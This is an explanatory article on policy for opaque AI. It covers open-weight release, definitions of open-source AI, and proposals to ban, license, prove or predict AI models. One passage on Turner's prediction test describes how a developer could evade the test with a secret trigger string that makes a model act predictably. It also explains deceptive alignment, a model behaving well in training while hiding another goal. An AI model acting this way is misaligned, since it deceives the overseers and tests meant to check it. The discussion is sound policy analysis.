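# Restricting or licensing opaque AI systems, and the release of model weights and training data

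## What do “opaque”, “open-weight” and “licensed” mean?

Modern AI models learn their behaviour from data, and the people who build them often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. In one policy debate about such models, critics want governments to ban, license or penalise systems that nobody can explain. In another, researchers, companies and governments argue over whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download, and how that affects security. The two debates get confused because people use “transparency” to mean both access to a model and understanding of how it works. A developer can publish every file behind a model and still be unable to explain any of its outputs.

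### The parts of a model

A large model starts as an architecture, which is the plan of its layers and their connections. Training then sets the weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and the fairly short program that runs them (the inference or deployment code) can run a private copy. They can also fine-tune the copy, meaning train it further to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the part that matters most for governance because they hold the result of a very expensive process in a form that anyone can reuse.

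The training code records how the developer cleaned and filtered the data and which settings the training used. An outsider can use the code to check the method or reuse it, but rebuilding the model also requires the training data and the computing power. A researcher who has the data can check whether it includes a certain book or test question, search it for skews, or train a new model with some of it left out.

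Documentation is the easiest part to publish. It usually includes a model card (intended uses, known limits and test scores), a data card summarising the dataset, and a technical report. Readers can learn from these what the developer claims, but to check the scores they also need the test data and evaluation code.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme the Linux Foundation backs, divides a complete release into 17 such components and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation. The middle class adds the code, and the top class adds the datasets and the intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken during training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that even a top-class release does not guarantee that someone who repeats the training will get identical weights.

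### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why a person affected by an algorithm's decision may be unable to find out how it was made. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds the workings to protect a trade secret, stop people from gaming the system, or avoid scrutiny. The second is lack of expertise, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is complexity. Training fits a machine-learning model's numbers to the data whether or not a human could follow the result, and at a large enough scale even specialists cannot.

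An invented lender shows how differently these respond to publication. Suppose it scores applicants like this:

score = 500 + 2 × (income in thousands of dollars) − 40 × (payments missed in two years) + 5 × (years at current address)

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 520. An applicant with an income of $40,000, three missed payments and four years at one address scores 500 + 80 − 120 + 20 = 480, so the lender refuses them. If the lender keeps the formula secret, the applicant cannot tell why, so even a model this simple is opaque.

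Once the lender publishes the formula, the secrecy is gone. There was never any complexity to remove, and the expertise a reader needs has shrunk to arithmetic. The applicant can see that one missed payment fewer would have brought the score to exactly 520. The applicant can also start an argument, for instance that points for years at one address are unfair to people who rent. (Why the penalty is 40 and not 30 remains unknown unless the lender also publishes the data from which it derived the number.)

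The lender could instead use a network with seven billion weights to turn down the same applicant, and publish all the weights. This too ends the secrecy about the weights, and an expert can repeat the calculation exactly. But reading the weights aloud at one per second would take about 220 years, and no single weight represents the effect of a missed payment. That effect is spread over many weights and depends on everything else in the application. The expert can rerun the case with two missed payments instead of three and see whether the decision changes. The result is real evidence about this applicant, but it doesn't provide a rule for the next one, for whom the same change may have a different effect. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't remove the opacity that comes from complexity, and it barely lowers the expertise barrier. If the lender withholds the training data, some secrecy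 remains as well.

Developers encounter this remaining part, inherent opacity, even in models for which they hold every file, so it does not come from companies hiding things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for publication, acknowledges in its commentary *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that the behaviour of large language models is often “unpredictable and inexplicable”. Neither statement means that explanation is impossible in principle, and how far interpretability research has narrowed the gap is a separate question.

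### From a company's servers to a full download

Publication is also a matter of degree. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, based on how developers released their systems between 2018 and 2022. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the model, as was initially the case with DeepMind's language model Gopher. The next level is staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model, smallest first, over nine months while it studied the risks.

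With hosted access, people use the model through a website or an app, and it runs on the developer's machines. An API, a connection through which other programs send requests, also lets outsiders run tests in bulk, and some providers let them fine-tune the model. The provider still sees the traffic and can cut a user off. People who download a model can run it wherever they like, out of the developer's sight, and can remove safety controls such as content filters. A fully open release adds all the remaining parts, including the training data.

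Staged release is hard to place on this line because it describes a timetable more than an amount of access. It can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a finer version with seven levels. It separates APIs that only answer requests from those that allow fine-tuning, and complete releases whose terms restrict use from those without restrictions. Solaiman gives BLOOM, a multilingual language model from an international project of over 1,000 researchers, as an example of a fully open system. BLOOM is one level lower in the newer version because its terms restrict how people may use it.

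For regulators, the big step on this scale is from API to download, when the developer permanently loses control of the copies. How much the public gains from that step depends on hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 each, eight cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, though renting avoids that upfront bill. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) could run on a personal computer.

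### The dispute over “open source”

Companies often call a downloadable model “open source”. In software, the term has had a fairly settled meaning since the late 1990s. Programmers write source code, and anyone who has it may read it, change it, rebuild the program and pass it on. Programmers don't write a neural network's weights, so it was unclear what would count as the network's source.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most of the famous downloadable models don't meet the definition. When volunteers tried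 it out on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5, which are known mainly to researchers, passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing parts, restrictive terms or both.

The strongest complaints came from people who wanted the definition to require more openness. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold the data defeats its own purpose. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the public could not reproduce the process used to build such systems, and that the Initiative had fitted its standard to products already on the market. The Initiative answered that the law often lets developers train on data that they may not share, such as medical records.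 It argued that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

Its director, Stefano Maffulli, also replied under Schneier's post that the definition obliges developers to release whatever data they legally can. The critics misjudged that intention, but they had a point about the text, which requires only a full description of the data and a list of where to get the public and purchasable portions. The obligation to share appears in the Initiative's FAQ.

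Meta objected from the opposite side. Its spokesperson said that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that the old ones do not capture today's models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Others thought the exercise pointless. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, told FOSS Force (2025) that companies were still calling things open source that were not. Amanda Brock of the advocacy group OpenUK preferred to drop the phrase and describe each component separately.

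Schneier's comparison of training data to source code is only half right. Source code lets people rebuild a program and read what it will do. Training data helps them rebuild a model but does not help them much to understand what it will do, because knowing what a model was trained on is far from knowing what it learned. If the critics had won outright, outsiders could have reproduced the models but still not explained them.

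Governments have since moved towards Brock's approach. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and adopted a non-binding text in which they state that openness “is not binary” and propose four labels.

| Label | Weights and code to run them | Training code | Training data | Copyright licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All | Open source |
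| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible; then a detailed description | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country |

This is less of a defeat for the Open Source Initiative than it seems. Its director had insisted in 2025 that open source is a threshold which a system either meets or does not, according to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The text, which the Initiative helped to draft, still sets a minimum standard for the label “Open Source AI”. The text's data standard is even stricter than the Initiative's own, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledged, because it excuses developers from publishing data only when publishing is impossible.

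The G7's definition of “Open Weights” is narrower than common usage. Under it, Llama would count as “Weights Available” because its terms are restrictive. Most writers call any model with downloadable weights open-weight, whatever its terms. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), for example, uses this broader definition. The broader definition works better for security questions because people can run a downloaded model even if they ignore its terms. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users applied Meta's models to military purposes that Meta's terms explicitly prohibited.

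### Two meanings of “licence”, and four kinds of rule

Those terms are a copyright licence, which is an owner's permission to copy and use a work. The legal basis for licensing weights is uncertain. *The Model Openness Framework* treats them as data and recommends data licences over software ones, while the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers them. A government licence is official permission to build, release or use a system where doing so would otherwise be illegal, much as a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine. A model can therefore be illegal to release even if its copyright licence is as generous as possible.

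Government licensing is one of four kinds of rule in these debates, and the invented lender can illustrate all four.

Under a ban, the lender could not use the network for credit decisions, however accurate it was. The legislature would need a test that separates the three-term formula from the network and also classifies the many models in between.

If the government requires a licence, the network is illegal until an authority has examined and approved it. The effect of this requirement depends on what the lender has to prove and whether anyone can judge the proof.

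A penalty or liability rule lets the lender go ahead and pay later. The lender pays penalties to the state for breaking a rule, while liability means compensating whoever was harmed. A court can order compensation without deciding whether the model was opaque, but opacity still makes a claim harder to prove, since the applicant may have to show that the refusal was wrongful and the evidence for that is inside the network. The law can reduce this difficulty by making the lender prove that the refusal was sound.

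A duty to disclose requires the lender to give information to the public, a regulator or the applicant. That information might be the weights, a summary of the training data (which some laws now require from developers), or just the fact that a model made the decision. Such a duty removes secrecy, so it makes the formula almost fully transparent but does little to explain the network. A duty to give each applicant the true reasons for a refusal goes much further. A lender whose model yields no reasons cannot comply, so in practice the duty bans such models.

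Lawmakers can apply the same four approaches to publishing weights: forbid it above some level of capability, require permission first, hold the developer liable for what others do with the model, or require the developer to provide information with the release. Timing matters more here than in the lender's case, because a lender that loses in court can switch off its network, while a developer can't recall copies of the weights. A penalty may discourage the developer from releasing another model, but it can't undo the earlier release.

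## What would a rule against opaque AI forbid?

People who want to restrict opaque AI disagree about which kind of opacity is the problem. Some object to secrecy, some to complexity where a simpler model would work as well, and some to any powerful system whose behaviour nobody can guarantee or predict. These objections lead to different rules, so one rule can allow a network that another forbids.

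### Secret systems in public agencies

The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, made an early call for such a rule in October 2017. Its *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) recommended that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using "black box" AI. The recommendation covers systems that an agency buys, software it writes itself, and ready-trained models it adopts without review. The report's reason was due process, the principle that the state must give people a fair chance to contest decisions against them.

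At a minimum, the text calls for systems that outsiders can audit, test and review. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, institute co-founder Kate Crawford explained that people should be able to know how a system that makes decisions about them works and how it performed in tests. She added that an agency can sometimes disclose this without disclosing the code. On that reading, a welfare office could use a network with seven billion weights if outsiders could test it, but not a three-term formula that the vendor kept secret.

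The agency carries the burden and has to stop using the system if it can't meet it. The recommendation doesn't name an enforcer or say how good the test results must be. The institute filled part of this gap in 2018 with a plan for algorithmic impact assessments. According to Route Fifty's *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards* (2018), an agency would disclose how an algorithm works mathematically, what data it needs, and who will influence and interpret its outputs. It would then inform the public and monitor the system in use, with outside audits. Informing the public matters because a city can otherwise use algorithms secretly, as New Orleans did for six years with predictive-policing algorithms from the company Palantir.

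Disclosure can help outsiders find serious errors that secrecy would hide, even in a system they don't fully understand. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) describes software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of several people's DNA. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, a series of accuracy problems came to light, and the software went out of use. A judge later noted that, for samples from four or more people, estimates of the chance of a wrong conclusion reached over 50%. Disclosure does leave inherent opacity in place. According to R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability*, two opponents of such rules, Levey and Hagemann, argued that transparency requirements cannot work for machine learning because the techniques are opaque anyway, and that the requirements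 would damage trade secrets.

Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, want a stronger rule for criminal cases. Courts would presume that any AI must be a “glass box”, which lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand, and the government would need strong evidence to justify an exception. Today the burden often falls on the defendant. New York's highest court, for example, expected the defence to show a “particularized” need before examining DNA software.

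### Interpretable unless nothing simpler works as well

Cynthia Rudin proposed a similar default well beyond the courts in a statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*. She asked for a ban on black-box models in high-stakes decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. At a minimum, the ban would cover bail and parole, home loans, and many healthcare decisions.

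The rule applies to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and to uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. Rudin accepts that complex models do better with images, speech and text, though she also promotes image-processing networks whose reasoning people can see. She would allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate or whose results people can easily check.

Under the definition in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a "black box" may be complex or merely proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque only because it is secret. According to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the documentation for COMPAS suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

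The same paper compares COMPAS, which may draw on more than 130 factors, with a model that a machine-learning algorithm built from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. That model has only three rules, and predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The two models have similar error rates on the Florida data, so under Rudin's rule the seller could not market COMPAS in its secret form for this purpose.

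Rudin suggests that authorities could hold companies accountable for making and selling a black box if an equally accurate transparent model exists, and she compares the offence to false advertising. This works more like a penalty than a licence, since a company can sell its model without prior approval and is penalised only if someone produces such an alternative. A court would compare the two models' errors on the same data and would not have to decide whether anyone understands the network.

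The condition “can be constructed” is hard to disprove, because a seller that tried and failed to build a simple model hasn't shown that nobody could. “Equally accurate” needs a margin, since two models will rarely tie exactly, and Rudin does not give one. Someone also has to decide which models count as interpretable, which in her view depends on the field. People dispute how often simple models match complex ones, which is a question for evidence.

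Rudin has a weaker proposal that avoids some of these problems. Organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Black boxes would remain legal if organisations met this requirement, but they would have to try interpretable methods, and buyers could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the opacity. She also warned that the full ban, if governments applied it too broadly, could drive companies away from fields where machine learning might benefit society.

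Without the exception for tasks that need a complex model, the rule would be far harsher. Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised this problem in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* (2022). The European Union's draft AI Act said at the time that users must be able to “interpret” the output of high-risk systems, and Grady argued that a strict reading would amount to a ban on neural networks. It would even cover random forests, an older method that combines the answers of many decision trees, sometimes thousands. A person can follow any one of the trees, but the result depends on all of them together.

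Grady's objection is hard to answer because speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all run on neural networks, so a strict interpretability rule would ban most modern machine learning wherever it applied. His example is an emergency service that uses speech recognition, where callers care more that the system works than how. For bank loans, however, he agrees with Rudin that interpretability matters most. Rudin's rule permits a neural network wherever nothing simpler performs as well, so his objection mostly doesn't apply to it.

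Grady also argues that people can game a system they understand, as students might if they learned what an automatic essay marker rewards. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be safe to publish, because the only way to raise it would be to improve the thing it measures. That is plausible for a credit score that depends on paying bills, but less so for an essay marker, since the features a program can easily count are only rough signs of good writing.

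### Illegal until the maker justifies it

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making high-risk AI illegal by default. Before selling a system, a provider would have to show that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Licensed providers would face continuing audits and might have to renew their licences, much as older drivers do.

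The rule would apply to high-risk uses of AI, and opacity is a reason to act early. The two argue that regulators have too little money and staff to work out how an opaque system operates after it has done harm, so the company should do that work beforehand. They take their list of high-risk uses from the EU's draft Act, which included hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A government could begin with the largest companies, for instance by requiring basic proof of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. Licence fees could help fund the regulator.

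Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish an explanation, which tells people how a system reached a decision, from a justification, which shows that the decision is lawful and fair. They want both, but concede that explaining an individual decision by a deep network may be nearly impossible. In such cases they would accept other means of accountability, so an opaque system could get a licence.

Malgieri and Pasquale give an example in which researchers found that people who had searched the web for information on Parkinson's disease moved the computer mouse with tiny tremors that only machine learning could detect. They would license healthcare providers to use this signal for early diagnosis but refuse a licence to a firm that wanted to discriminate against the people it identified. The model is equally opaque in both cases, so their decision depends on how it would be used.

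Malgieri and Pasquale also have a good argument for deciding whether to allow a system before it launches. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, after large numbers of people had started using them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but they report that many users suffered emotional distress, which a decision before launch would have prevented.

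It is less clear how an official would make that decision. "Appropriate" and "fair" are so broad that an authority could approve or refuse almost anything, depending on how strict it was. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that the technical standards bodies the EU planned to rely on were not equipped to judge civil rights questions, and that American courts might treat some licensing as a restriction on free speech. Their article is also inconsistent about scope, since most of it concerns high-risk systems but one passage extends the requirement to all AI systems before sale.

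### A proof for every program

The most demanding proposal would replace officials' judgement with a formal proof, supplied by the developer, that the system meets safety standards. Computer hardware would enforce the rule by running only programs that come with such a proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) compares the proposal to drug approval.

The developer would first use AI, including neural networks, to discover how to do a task. AI would then write an ordinary program to do the task, along with a proof that the program obeys a precise specification. Although such proofs are hard to find, they are easy to check. A checker for one widely used proof language takes only 300 lines of code, so people would not have to trust or understand the AI that found the proof.

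Tegmark and Omohundro say that the programs in use would "generally not be neural networks", because language models look too messy to verify. They expect little loss of performance, because they think networks are uniquely good at learning but have no special advantage once the learning is over. This is a conjecture, and they give no example of anyone converting a language model into verified code. They would still let opaque systems recommend actions, as long as each action came with its own proof of safety.

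They insist on proof because tests can find only some of the flaws. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so either a safety property holds in all of them, and a proof exists, or there is some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable attacker might find.

They also admitted that much of what the scheme needed did not exist, including AI that could verify large programs automatically, tamper-proof hardware and usable specifications. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, which leaves specifications as the harder problem. It is fairly easy to state formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but nobody knows how to formally state “don't drive humanity extinct.”

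*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real general-purpose AI safe. He argues that such a proof would rest on current physics and might become irrelevant when physicists revise it, and that a design simple enough to prove things about might need an impossible amount of computing power. His point about physics is strongest against claims about the world, such as that a new molecule will harm nobody, and weaker against narrow claims about software, such as that a program never sends data over a network.

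### Turner's prediction test

A developer who cannot prove anything about a network might still understand it well enough to predict what it will do. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed making such prediction a legal requirement. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and Turner wanted developers to forecast those probabilities.

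1. The government chooses hundreds of varied prompts, with new ones for every attempt. Turner's example of a prompt is “In the year 2042, humans finally”.
2. The developers write down the probabilities that they expect, without running the model. They may use other AI systems as helpers only if they can predict those systems to the same standard.
3. The model then runs on the prompts, and the examiners compare its real probabilities with the forecasts.
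4. If the average error is above a fixed tolerance, the developers may not deploy the model. Turner suggested that they might also have to pass at regular points during training before they could continue.

Turner left the exact scoring formula open. The KL divergence is a common way to compare probabilities. It is zero for a perfect forecast and grows as the forecast gets worse. Suppose that only three tokens could follow the prompt: “unlocked”, “achieved” and “left”. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the developers forecast 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

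error = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.04 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Developers who knew nothing and gave each token a probability of one third would have an error of about 0.20 nats. Picking the most likely token is not enough to do better. Developers who put 0.98 on "unlocked" and 0.01 on each of the others would have an error of about 0.96, because they had almost ruled out two tokens that the model often produces. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, which makes the task much harder.

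Turner thought that people could not make such detailed forecasts without learning a lot about what happens inside the model. Companies would also have a commercial reason to fund that research. A developer who claimed that a new model was only a slight variation on an approved one would have to show that it was.

Readers of the post found several problems with the test. One said that it would ban all machine learning, since nobody can predict even how a simple network will classify a badly drawn 9. Turner largely agreed that it was too strict. He thought that predicting the behavior of a language model with two layers and 6.3 million weights, tiny by today's standards, would probably take serious effort and a research breakthrough. He did not mind if nobody could train new frontier models for a long time, but he worried that no amount of understanding might be enough to pass.

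Others described ways a developer could cheat. One was to train a model to act stupidly, and so predictably, unless the prompt began with a secret string of characters. Volkswagen did something similar when it designed cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Another was to push the model towards simple statistics about which word tends to follow which, then forecast its output from a table of those statistics. Turner was concerned about the secret string, but he thought the second trick would make the model noticeably worse.

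The objection that changed his mind involved deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training while waiting for a chance to pursue some other goal. Such a model could imitate ordinary web text almost perfectly. Developers could then forecast its behavior by becoming good at predicting web text, and their forecasts would hold until the model had reason to stop pretending. Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) had already argued, similarly, that skill at predicting a model on one task need not carry over to the situations that matter. Hubinger wanted developers to show that they understood their models, with stricter demands for more capable ones, but acknowledged that nobody knew how they could show this.

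On 26 June 2023 Turner withdrew the claim that passing the test would be enough to justify deploying a powerful model. He now favoured an indefinite ban on such models, with prediction as one test among several. On 26 March 2024 he dropped the proposal altogether, because he had stopped believing in deceptive alignment and so no longer thought that training large language models was inherently dangerous.

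The second withdrawal removes the motive for the test without fixing the test itself. A deceptive model could still pass, which matters to people who fear such models, and everyone else has much less reason to impose a test this strict. Even a perfect score would show only that a model is predictable, and Turner agreed with a reader that developers might correctly forecast harmful behaviour.

A milder version that doesn't require anyone to forecast individual tokens seems more useful. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggests giving evaluators the results of one set of tests and asking them to predict the results of another. The accuracy of their predictions would indicate how far to trust the tests.

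### One hiring model and one chatbot

Suppose a private company uses a neural network to score job applicants from a spreadsheet of their qualifications, experience and test results. Another company offers the public a general-purpose chatbot. Both companies keep their models secret, and nobody can explain either model's outputs.

| Rule | Hiring model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Public agencies may not use secret or untested systems | Not covered, because the employer is private | Not covered, unless a public agency uses it |
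| Interpretable models are the default for high-stakes decisions | Illegal if a simple model predicts as well | Legal for ordinary conversation |
| Every high-risk system must be interpretable | Illegal | Illegal for any high-risk use |
| High-risk systems need a licence | Illegal until the provider justifies it | Depends on how widely the law defines high risk |
| Powerful systems need a proof of safety | Probably too weak to be an early target | Cannot run in its present form |
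| Developers must predict a powerful model's outputs | Not covered | Illegal until its developers can forecast it |

The first rule applies only to public agencies, so it does not cover the hiring model. Campolo and colleagues asked only for further research and policymaking on hiring software. If a city's school authority used the same network to choose teachers, the authority would have to open the network to outside testing or stop using it.

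Hiring fits Rudin's wording because a job deeply affects someone's life and the data can go in a spreadsheet, though hiring is not on her minimum list. The company would have to switch to a points formula if somebody built one that predicted good employees equally well. Under the licensing plan, it could perhaps keep the network but would have to justify every kind of data the network uses. Malgieri and Pasquale mention religion, ethnic origin and the likelihood of maternity leave as data an employer does not need to collect.

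A proof would be of limited help with hiring, because there is no agreed mathematical definition of fair hiring. A developer could prove that a formula gives an applicant the same score whichever sex is recorded, but the formula could still be unfair to women if it marks down gaps in employment, which might reflect maternity leave.

The licensing plan is the hardest rule to apply to the chatbot. Malgieri and Pasquale criticised the EU's draft Act for classing chatbots as limited risk, citing a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged. Under their broadest wording, the chatbot would need a licence before launch. The proof and prediction rules would remove it from the market, along with every rival that runs on a large neural network.

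Rudin's rule would not apply to the chatbot until somebody used it for a decision that the rule covers. If a bank's staff pasted mortgage applications into it and followed its advice, the bank would be breaking the rule, because it would be using a black box for a task that a short points formula may do just as well. This would be true even though the developer had not changed the model.

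## Is it wrong in itself to rely on AI that nobody can explain?

Many proposals to restrict opaque AI rest on practical worries, such as hidden errors or dangerous behaviour. Some critics argue that relying on unexplained AI wrongs people even when it works well. Suppose the invented lender's network predicts defaults better than any simple formula, passes every test for bias, and rejects an applicant who would have defaulted, but nobody can tell the applicant why. The decision was correct, so if the lender wronged the applicant, it can only have done so by failing to give reasons.

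### Reasons that people can use

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to an explanation from institutions like this one, whatever the law requires.

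1. Some institutions have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as courts and welfare offices.
2. People under such an institution have a weighty interest in being able to stand up for themselves. They need to influence its rules, plan their conduct around them, and get mistakes corrected.
3. They cannot do this without knowing the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can supply this information at a cost that everyone could reasonably accept.
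5. Such institutions therefore owe people explanations.

Vredenburgh argues that most people need the reasons for a decision, not only evidence that it was unfair. Kyle Behm's family was able to act on evidence alone. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, took a personality test each time, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on the strength of the score alone. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. People who learn that they were turned down for a job because of their credit score are unlikely to know what the employer took the score to measure, or that it measures trustworthiness badly.

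The claim about cost is harder to defend for neural networks. Vredenburgh asks only for the general rule and the reasons behind it, not for an account of every calculation. Her example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare recipients. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the government had produced their own notice.

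That algorithm was simple, but for a large network there may be no accurate rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests that an institution could fit a simpler model to the network's outputs and use it to explain the network's decisions. She concedes that the simpler model may be inaccurate and may give people a false sense of understanding. The lender's applicant could spend a year avoiding missed payments because the explanation cited them, when the network's decision had depended mostly on something else.

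She would also provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. An adviser would have solved much of that problem without anyone inspecting the software.

When even an expert could give only a rough and partly wrong explanation of a procedure, Vredenburgh's answer depends on what the institution is distributing. The right to an explanation doesn't apply when little is at stake. When an institution distributes important benefits, a rough explanation may be enough, as long as it leaves everyone equally well placed to compete. When it imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to follow the rules. She rejects a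 general ban on complex procedures as "unacceptably costly", because an accurate algorithm can also help distribute benefits fairly.

Vredenburgh's prohibition is stricter than Rudin's in one respect, since it makes no exception for a black box when no simpler model performs as well. But it covers fewer decisions, and its boundary between harms and lost benefits is awkward. Being fired is presumably a harm, while not being hired is the loss of a possible benefit, so the rule might forbid a school district to use a neural network to dismiss teachers but still let it use the same network to recruit them. For hiring, Vredenburgh defends the approach of US discrimination law, which requires employers to justify their methods once there is evidence of unfairness.

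### Power that citizens cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher focuses more on citizens as a whole than on any one applicant. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms shape and limit how people can take part in decisions. He argues that it threatens legitimacy, the quality that gives a public authority the right to impose its decisions by force.

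1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know the purpose of this arrangement, which wastes less space than a human one, but they need another algorithm to find their way around. He fears that governments will gradually end up in the same position because each new system performs better than what it replaces.

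Danaher argues that to respect people as equals, an authority that coerces them must let them examine the factors its system uses, although they needn't know every detail. In his view, it isn't enough for citizens to know that a tax office's software picks out likely evaders.

Danaher thinks that systems people could examine in this way would be very hard to build, partly because of secrecy and complexity. Frank Pasquale, co-author of the licensing proposal, had discussed the laws that protect such secrecy at length in 2015. Danaher adds that programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones until hardly anyone could understand the whole. Even successful interpretability research might not satisfy him, because a model that only specialists could follow would leave the power with them.

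Yet Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of such systems. He judges a procedure by its results as well as by how it treats people, and he thinks algorithms can improve both. Understaffed tax agencies could catch more evasion, and well-built software might be less biased than officials who single out minorities without realising it. But he ends pessimistically, because he doubts that human review or any other remedy he considers would by itself restore people's ability to take part.

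The premise about understanding seems too strong. Most citizens can't follow how a central bank sets interest rates or how engineers certify a bridge, but they accept these decisions, partly because somebody has to defend them to a parliament or a court. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only through the violations of rights that follow from it. If that is correct, an opaque system that violated nobody's rights would be legitimate, and its opacity would not be wrong in itself.

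Other philosophers think that good results are not enough to justify relying on AI that nobody can explain. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses Seth Lazar's view that people must be able to check the power that others exercise over them through AI, even if it serves the common good. That is a good reason to require an agency to publish and publicly defend the factors its system uses. It supports a prohibition only where an agency coerces people and cannot meet that requirement at all.

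### Human judgement is opaque too

If it were always wrong to make a decision without a true explanation, many human decisions would be wrong too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out that officials who assess loan applicants or the risk of reoffending rely heavily on hunches. They quote a researcher who says a loan officer's decision depends largely on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent plausible reasons afterwards.

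Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the objection in order to reject it.

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

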